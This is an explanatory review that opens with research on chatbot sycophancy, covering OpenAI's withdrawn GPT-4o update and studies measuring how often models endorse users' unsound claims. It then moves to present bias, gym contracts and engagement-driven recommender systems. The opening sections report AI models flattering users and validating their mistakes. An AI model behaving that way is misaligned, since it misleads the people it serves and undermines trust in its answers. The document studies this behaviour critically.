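A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other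 changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions could not show whether the model was sycophantic, because users would be expected to rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

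### Sycophancy in 2026

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish sycophancy from agreement that a user deserves. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a chatbot and recorded whether each user's claim was sound. They measured how often each of 14 models endorsed or let pass a claim it should have challenged. The rate ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, so severe sycophancy is not inevitable in a chatbot. The most recent models tested were from the generation of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and newer ones may do better or worse.

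The chatbots approved of users' mistakes at an average rate of 34.2 percent when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Personalisation, which is meant to help a chatbot serve each user's interests, here also made the chatbots more likely to approve of that user's mistakes.

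These messages were written to provoke sycophancy, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic report on real conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy also changed substantially when users phrased the same thing as a question instead of an assertion.

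It is also uncertain how much of this comes from learning from approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether people in three datasets of human preferences chose the more agreeable of two answers. Excluding ties, they did about 59 percent of the time in two datasets and 52 percent in the third. With β = 1, that would give the more agreeable answer an advantage of about 0.36 or 0.10. Some of this preference is legitimate, because users are often right. But when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, people in one dataset favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while people in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets differed in who gave the ratings and what they were asked to do, so a developer may reduce the problem by changing how she collects ratings. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so they could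 not measure how much training would magnify the advantage.

Approval from an automated judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when the users were factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model separately on the instructions for each of 20 values, and on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time when trained on the values and 36.9 percent when trained on their opposites. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

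Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy appears before a model learns from preferences. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. After this stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

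Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find that when sycophancy appears in training depends on the behaviour. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the user's question, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But they largely kept their original answer when the user simply objected to it. Every model with further training gave way to such objections more often.

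Learning from approval is one of several causes of sycophancy. It may also affect a chatbot before preference training, since OpenAI says that the example answers used for fine-tuning can come from existing models, which may have learned to please people. A developer who stopped using ratings would avoid adding to the problem in the way OpenAI probably did with GPT-4o, but would still need to check the example answers for sycophancy and test whether the finished chatbot tells users when they are wrong.

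## Intertemporal choice: costs now, benefits later

People often have to weigh an immediate benefit against a later cost, or the reverse. A flattering answer, for example, is pleasant at once but may leave a quarrel unrepaired, which can do harm for years. People can choose badly in these cases even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Someone who skips the gym tonight may sincerely plan to go tomorrow, and then skip it again. Such choices raise two separate questions: whether an observer should respect a person's impatience when it is consistent, and what to conclude when it depends on how soon the costs and benefits arrive.

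### Is steady impatience a preference?

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses weight with each year of delay. Economists can infer it from saving, since households that save little seem to discount the future heavily. Beshears and colleagues estimate that households' saving implies a rate of around 5 percent a year. At that rate, enjoyment 40 years away counts for about 14 percent as much as the same enjoyment today.

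The Stern report, an influential 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1 percent in its main analysis. At that rate, harm a century from now counts for about 90 percent as much as harm today, compared with less than 1 percent at a rate of 5 percent. Recommendations about climate policy therefore depend heavily on which rate an economist thinks is right.

The Stern report argues that the welfare of future generations matters as much as our own. The only reason it accepts for giving their welfare less weight is that humanity might die out first, which it considers unlikely. Several prominent economists, including Frank Ramsey and Amartya Sen, have also rejected discounting welfare merely because it comes later. By the same reasoning, a person may discount a benefit within her own life for the risk that she will die before receiving it. But for a 40-year-old American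 in 1996, the risk of dying was 0.22 percent a year, which accounts for less than a twentieth of a 5 percent discount rate.

The case for respecting the 5 percent discount rate is stronger when the same person bears the costs and receives the benefits. People who emit carbon today cannot consent on behalf of those who will suffer from it. But a worker who spends freely now and lives modestly at seventy is using her own money for her own life, and an official who made her save as if she discounted at 0.1 percent would override a consistent judgment. One could reply that the seventy-year-old has no say either, because the money is gone by the time she can object. The 5 percent rate may also partly reflect a failure to foresee medical costs.

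*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a discount rate or estimate one from behaviour. Suppose a worker declines to give up 4 units of enjoyment now for 6 units in 20 years. If she discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the later benefit is worth only about 2.3 units to her today, so she is right to decline by her own standards. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.1 percent will infer that the later benefit would give her at most about 4.1 units of enjoyment, when it would give her 6. Even if the learner estimates her rate correctly, its developer has to decide whether a system that plans her pension should use that rate.

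### Plans that reverse

Many people do not discount the future at a constant rate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A constant rate could not produce this reversal, because a one-day wait would always reduce a payment's value by the same percentage.

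Economists often describe the pattern with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person multiplies costs and benefits in the present and in each later period by the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, which reduces the weight a little more with each period. The factor β applies once to everything that is not immediate. When β is 1 the discount rate is constant, and the further β falls below 1, the stronger the person's present bias. The Boltzmann model's rationality parameter is also written β, but it is unrelated and equals 1 in all the calculations below.

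Beshears and colleagues work through an example with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. An investment costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, so its undiscounted gain is 2. When the person considers it in advance, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, and she halves both:

−½ · 4 + ½ · 6 = +1

When the time comes to pay, she halves only the benefit:

−4 + ½ · 6 = −1

She therefore plans to invest, and then changes her mind.

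If her choices follow these values with Boltzmann noise, she will invest 73 percent of the time when she commits in advance and 27 percent of the time when she decides on the spot. A Boltzmann-rational learner will infer a value of +1 from the advance choices and −1 from those made on the spot. If it pools the two, its estimate will depend on how many of each it has. With equal numbers, she invests half the time, and the learner will infer that she is indifferent. If nine out of ten recorded choices were made on the spot, it will infer a value of about −0.78.

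The advance choices have the right sign but understate the gain, because the person multiplies both the cost and the benefit by β. A learner that knew β could divide by it and recover the gain of 2, but it could not work out β from these two values alone. A β of 0.8, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 11.25 would produce the same two values, with a gain of only 1.25. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies such limits formally.

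### Naive and sophisticated people

People with the same present bias may behave differently depending on whether they know about it. A naive person believes she will carry out her plans. In the example, she might decide every week to invest the following week and never invest. A sophisticated person foresees she will change her mind, so she may look for a way to commit herself, such as having her employer deduct the money from her pay.

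Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for somewhere to eat. Both prefer a vegetarian café when they think about it in advance, but find doughnuts hard to resist up close. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner with no concept of temptation would struggle to explain either route, because Alice walked past the turning for a nearer doughnut shop and Beth did not take the shortest way to the café.

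The researchers built a learner that allows for both types. It calculates how probable the observed route would be under many combinations of tastes, discount rates and amounts of random error, with and without naivety. It infers from Alice's route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not by much, because she did not resist the doughnuts.

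In another test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random error. The 0.59 figure is not much better than even, and it depends on the learner's prior assumptions. It rises if large random errors are assumed to be unlikely.

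Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. They had seen earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café, which made these explanations more natural. The learner's reasoning therefore resembles ordinary human judgment, but such judgments about other people's preferences may still be wrong.

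### Gym contracts

Gym membership data show both what people plan and what they do. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England, where staff swiped a card at every visit. At two of the clubs, the standard options were a monthly membership for $70 to $85 that ran until cancelled, a discounted annual membership, and a ten-visit pass for $100.

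The researchers studied 866 people who started on a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, they went 4.4 times a month on average and paid $17.27 per visit. About 80 percent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits with ten-visit passes. A learner that saw only their contracts would infer that they wanted to exercise about twice a week, since an $80 monthly fee breaks even with the passes at eight visits, but it would infer much less interest in exercise if it saw only their visits.

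Members may have paid a high price per visit without making a mistake. A sophisticated person might choose a monthly fee because each visit is then free, which makes her more likely to go. It is harder to explain why members were slow to leave. On average, they let 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187, although they could cancel in person or by letter. Monthly members were also 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they paid extra to be able to leave at any time. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual members had to act to renew theirs.

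DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long people would put off cancelling if it took about $15 worth of effort and saved them $1 a day. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would wait about 5 days, and even one with a β of 0.5 would wait less than 15. A naive person with a β of 0.7 would wait over 60 days, about as long as the members did. Like the employees who kept meaning to raise their contributions, she always expects to cancel soon.

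Members may have overestimated how efficient they would be at getting things done, rather than how much self-control they would have. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. A survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall provides some direct evidence of overconfidence. Those who used a gym predicted 9.5 visits in the following month, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. But the people in the mall did not belong to those clubs, and the researchers did not check how often they went.

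### Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, measured present bias with tedious work. Over several weeks, participants from the University of California, Berkeley, transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and completed short games of Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, with the first batch of work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A lottery then selected one of these divisions for them to carry out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 at the end, so the choices affected when and how much they worked, but not their pay.

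The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they chose in advance and 24.1 when they chose on the day, a drop of about 9 percent. The researchers estimate β at 0.89 for work and 0.97 for choices between earlier and later payments. A person's present bias about work was almost unrelated to her present bias about money. One likely reason is that people can save or borrow, so they need not spend money when they receive it. A learner that estimated a customer's present bias from her choices about payments could therefore badly misjudge her present bias about exercise or diet.

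The researchers later offered participants a way to bind themselves, by making the lottery favour the division of tasks they chose in advance. When the offer was free, 59 percent accepted. In the earlier weeks, those who accepted had moved an average of 3.6 tasks out of the second week when they chose on the day, compared with 0.9 for those who declined. This suggests that many present-biased participants knew they would change their minds and wanted to stick to their plans.

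But 91 percent turned the offer down when it cost 25 cents. This is weak evidence that they did not care about their plans. Each task took less than a minute, so postponing 3.6 tasks saved about three minutes of work that day, and even someone who disliked changing her plans had little reason to pay to prevent it.

### How strong is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. The average β, where a value below 1 indicates present bias, was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work. There were signs that researchers were more likely to report present bias than its absence. Correcting for this gave values of 0.90 and 0.93 for work with two methods, but a third method left no clear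 present bias. The estimates for work came from only nine studies.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), a newer analysis of 86 studies, finds stronger effects. It estimates β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for other rewards. It finds that present bias is weakest for money, stronger for work, and strongest for things people consume.

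Experiments may also understate how present-biased people are in ordinary life. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when they knew their choice would take effect. In the experiment with Greek letters, each answer had only a small chance of taking effect.

The size of β determines which plans fail. If δ is 1, a person plans to invest whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, C. When the time comes, she invests only if the benefit exceeds C / β. For a cost of 4, the plans that fail are as follows:

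| Present bias | β | Benefits for which she plans to invest but does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average for money (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.94 | 4 to 4.26 |
| Work (Augenblick and colleagues) | 0.89 | 4 to 4.49 |
| Average for other rewards (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.75 | 4 to 5.33 |
| The worked example | 0.50 | 4 to 8 |

The worked example therefore assumes a stronger present bias than any of these averages. With a β of 0.89, the person would value the same investment at about +1.3 at the moment of choice and would usually go ahead. A learner that pooled her choices would infer a value of about 1.5, which is below the true gain of 2 but has the right sign. Present bias of ordinary strength will mislead a learner about the direction of a preference mainly when the later benefit is only a little larger than the immediate cost. Some people, however, are much more present-biased than average.

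### Impatience or difficult arithmetic

Some apparent impatience may come from difficulty working out what a delayed payment is worth. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this idea the way Oprea had tested attitudes to risk. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that required similar calculations, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 percent each time. The second payment is worth about $31, and impatience cannot affect its value because nobody has to wait for it.

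Participants undervalued immediate payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, much as they did with real delays. The researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the valuations of immediate payments and got a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. People who made larger errors with the immediate payments also tended to discount real delays more hyperbolically.

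Uncertainty could produce this pattern. Suppose someone values amounts that started at $50 and have since shrunk, and, like the unsure buyer of lottery tickets, she moves each valuation a fifth of the way towards $25. An amount that has shrunk once is worth $48, but she values it at $43.40, as if the first step had shrunk it by 13 percent. An amount that has shrunk 48 times is worth about $7, but she values it at about $10.60, as if each step had shrunk it by only 3.2 percent. If the steps were months, a learner would infer that she was very impatient about the first month and much more patient about later ones.

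Other results point to difficulty as a cause. When people valued real delays, those who were confident in their answers had nearly constant discount rates. Participants' discounting became more hyperbolic when the researchers described amounts or dates in a more complicated way. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They would have had less reason to follow it if their impatience had been a firm preference.

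These findings mainly concern choices about money, and they cast doubt on only some measurements of present bias. Researchers can instead postpone both payments equally, keeping the interval between them the same, and see whether people become more patient. Enke and colleagues found that complexity did not distort estimates made this way. The experiment with Greek letters made a similar comparison, since participants divided the same tasks at the same exchange rates on both occasions. People also don't need difficult arithmetic to see that a gym membership is poor value after they have stopped going. Some participants may also have been confused, as critics said of Oprea's lottery experiment.

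What would help depends on the cause. A calculator would help a saver who cannot work out what a delayed payment is worth, and the choices she made with it would be better evidence of what she wants. It would do little for a saver who understands the figures but keeps abandoning her plans.

### Planning and acting

If we call the undiscounted gain of 2 the right answer, we side with the person's plan against her choice on the day. This is natural, because at every earlier date she thinks the investment is worthwhile. She disagrees only when the time comes to invest, and once she has invested, she will be glad to receive the benefit.

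But when people plan to do something unpleasant, they may forget how tedious it is or fail to foresee how tired they will be. Someone who skips the gym after a sleepless night is using information she did not have when she planned to go. Augenblick and colleagues reduced this problem by having participants complete ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so that they knew what the work was like. Everyday plans rarely come with such a reminder. A person who always followed her plans might also put off pleasures she would have been right to enjoy.

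Beshears and colleagues conclude that when a person's plans and actions conflict in this way, her choices cannot reliably show what is good for her without further assumptions about what counts as her interest. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, favor neither the plans nor the actions. They treat the time of a decision as one example of a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not what they prefer. They assume that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option, and that the choices of other people do not show what they prefer.

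Suppose 73 percent of a population would invest when asked in advance, 27 percent would invest when asked on the spot, and nobody would invest on the spot after refusing in advance. Then 27 percent would invest either way, 27 percent would refuse either way, and 46 percent would agree in advance but refuse on the spot. The people who choose consistently are evenly divided, and the share of the whole population that prefers to invest could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. That share may be even less certain, because some people change their minds in the opposite direction. In the experiment with Greek letters, 29 percent of participants were inclined to take on more work on the day than they had planned, though random variation may explain some of these cases.

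*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a system acting in a person's interest could help her correct such inconsistencies by advising her. It might remind her of her plan and ask whether she still wants to follow it, leaving the decision to her. A developer could also record when people made each choice, so that the learner does not average their plans with their impulses. This would help only if the data included some plans, but a video feed collects mostly choices people make on the spot.

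## What recommender systems learn from engagement

Several of the conditions that Beshears and colleagues name apply at once to someone scrolling through a video feed. The next clip may start by itself, the enjoyment is immediate while the lost sleep comes later, and the company that picks the clips earns money from the viewer's attention.

The systems behind such feeds rank items by predicting what the user will do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

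In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues apply the distinction between revealed and normative preferences to these systems. They argue that designers wrongly assume that behaviour shows both what users rationally prefer and what is good for them. More data would not correct this error, and neither would removing the profit motive, because non-profit organisations and governments build algorithms on the same assumption.

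Morewedge and colleagues point out that an algorithm can learn habits people do not endorse, such as smoking, which most smokers want to quit. It also learns from what people want when they choose, not what they wanted beforehand or later wish they had chosen. Because recommender systems need many observations to predict well, they favour items that are already popular. Users then choose from what they are shown, which can make those items even more popular. The article is a short commentary, so the strength of its argument depends on how much engagement and interests differ in practice.

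### Potato chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, and the guest goes home wishing she had eaten less. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. They model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay, to show that the problem does not depend on greed.

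In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item for as long as she is interested. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. If she loses interest, she has had enough and gains nothing from further items. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W to her.

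A session therefore has two parts. While her interest lasts, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she stays only until an item fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and does not open the app if the expected utility is negative.

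Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q starts at 0.5. The platform can lengthen sessions by making its content more moreish or by making it interesting for longer:

| Change to the feed | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.67 | 3 | 6 |
| Interesting for much longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

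If sessions grow from two items to six, the user's utility may have tripled or fallen to zero, and the platform cannot tell which from session length. If p rises above 0.8, she stops using the platform altogether. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, although she had been getting worse off throughout the climb. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

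Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, however. Suppose v rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 5 as p approaches 1. Her utility is then highest, at 5, when p is 0.5 and she sees three items. Removing everything moreish would reduce it to 4. A platform that maximised session length would instead choose a p of about 0.88, at which she would see about 9.5 items and her utility would be zero.

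Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, then its content is more moreish (it creates a stronger urge to keep going), or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos would do the second if one short video could have taught her the same thing.

They also prove that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p is never above a, and the average value of an item is always within b of some figure v₀, the user loses at most

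2b · T + a · (v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

compared with the best available feed, where T is the session length under that best feed. With v₀ = 3, T = 2, b = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.56 out of a utility of roughly 4. With a at 0.5, the limit is 3.5, so the guarantee is almost worthless. In a poster summarising the work, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest calculus tutorials as a case where the most viewed item may well be the best, and clickbait as one where it may not be.

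Under the model, a platform could tell the cases apart in several ways. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. The platform could also insert reminders to take a break. Users who are still interested would carry on, while those staying only on impulse would often leave. Or it could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths and see whether satisfaction falls once sessions get long.

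The number of visits is a useful warning only if people predict their own behaviour accurately, as they do in the model. A naive user believes she will leave as soon as she has had enough. She expects to gain 4 from every visit, so she will keep coming back even if p is 0.9. Her sessions will then average 11 items and leave her 5 worse off on average, while the platform records long sessions and repeat visits.

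### Plans, limits and time away

Renting films by post made it possible to compare what people planned to watch with what they did on the day. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, kept an ordered list of DVDs they wanted, had three at home at a time and paid no late fees. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months in 2006. Volunteers rated films for their long-term benefits and short-term appeal, and the researchers used the ratings to place the whole catalogue on a scale from films people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, to films they simply want to watch, such as action films.

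Customers kept the worthier films longer. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Among 11,964 pairs of films that customers had ordered one after the other, customers returned the pair in the opposite order 13.3 percent of the time when the worthier film came first in the list, compared with 11.3 percent when it came second.

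This fits present bias, but the difference is small. It may understate the effect, because some customers had probably watched the first film before the second arrived, and so had no chance to change their minds. Morewedge and colleagues cite the study to support their claim that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix's algorithm recommends. The customers in the study chose among discs they had ordered themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about streaming.

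Researchers have also paid people to stop using a platform. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on digital self-control, describes the largest such study at the time, which compared 580 people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks with 1,081 who did not. Those who left spent more time with family and friends, watched more television and reported greater well-being. According to Morewedge and colleagues, they also used Facebook 22 percent less afterwards, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

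The gain in well-being was modest, at 0.09 standard deviations. A later study in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks found a gain of about 0.05. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) give both figures in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that mainly reports their own experiment on how much of their social media use people would rather avoid.

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39 percent reduction. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less. Using social media today therefore seems to make people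 use it more later.

Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89 percent set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. This is stronger evidence of a wish for self-control than the experiment with Greek letters, in which most people would not pay 25 cents to commit themselves to a few minutes of work.

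Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. A learner that assumed people wanted to spend all the time they did would therefore overestimate their desired use by about 45 percent. The error would also differ greatly between users, since self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

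Participants in this experiment had answered an advertisement, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a feature buried in a menu would probably have had less effect. The experiment also took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos became so widespread. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the experiment, adds that people seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems, which makes the naive user described above more realistic than one who foresees every session.

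People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. In the worked example, if 31 percent of the items in a session were unwanted, the user would still gain 3.1 out of a possible 4. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefit people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But these benefit estimates normally rest on what people choose or how much they would accept to give something up, so the habits that cause overuse could also inflate them.

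Having people stop using a product can also reveal harms that session records would not show. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Their emotional state did not change significantly. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

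A chatbot's answer can be useful and earn a thumbs-up while replacing a conversation the user would have been glad to have. The time people had spent with AI each day did not predict how much less lonely they became when they gave it up, so a developer could not have found the effect by looking for heavy users. The result is less certain than a measure of screen time, because participants reported their own loneliness and knew how long they had to go without AI. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it more might have refused.

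### Quick clicks and considered choices

A platform may record several kinds of behaviour, and people give some of them more thought than others. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied whether this affects how strongly an algorithm favours people of the user's own group. In their model, a post has a value of u to the user, and the probability that she clicks on it is

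P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · (1 − b · g)))

where g is 1 if the post comes from someone outside her group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when she acts quickly. Suppose a post from outside her group is worth 1 to her. If b is 0.5 when she is scrolling, she clicks 62 percent of the time, and a Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 scores the post at 0.5. If b is 0.1 when she stops to think, she clicks 71 percent of the time and the learner scores it at 0.9.

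Agan and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the bias was easier to detect in the algorithm than in the choices it had learned from. One reason is that an algorithm groups similar posts together, so a few users' bias against some posts can lower the ranking of many others.

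The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people tend to scroll through without much thought, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. Participants said how much they wanted to see each item. For American users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the same race, even when users wanted to see both equally. On average, posts from a user's own group in the bottom quarter of her preferences ranked nearly as high as posts from other groups in the second quarter. They found no such bias in the friend suggestions. The researchers found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

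The laboratory experiment is the better evidence that haste was responsible, because the researchers decided who had to hurry, whereas Facebook's two algorithms differ in other ways and outsiders do not know exactly how either works. Still, the results suggest that a platform could learn something closer to people's considered preferences without asking them, by giving more weight to actions they think about before taking.

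Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The differences below are in standard deviations:

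| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets. A system that learns preferences from time spent would infer that people prefer the algorithm's selection. But people said they preferred it only slightly overall, and that they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

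The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Agan and colleagues had found that more deliberate behaviour led to less favouritism by race and religion, but people may favour their own political side even on reflection.

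The new timeline drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it could not include polite tweets from the other side if the pool had none. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody used the new timeline, so the study does not show whether people would have been happier with it or kept coming back.

### The case for trusting behaviour

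A platform that ranked only by what people say they want would lose a lot of information. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than clicks, and people cannot ask for something they have never come across. Morewedge and colleagues add that people often know which of two things they like better without knowing why, so they may explain their tastes badly. For these reasons, they reject replacing behaviour entirely with stated preferences.

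Engagement also carries some information about what people say they want. Twitter's users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the latest tweets, and on Facebook, posts that people most wanted to see tended to rank higher. Past viewing may well predict tonight's viewing better than a survey would. But the prediction would be accurate even for someone who watches out of habit and wishes she didn't, so its accuracy is not evidence that the platform has identified what is good for her.

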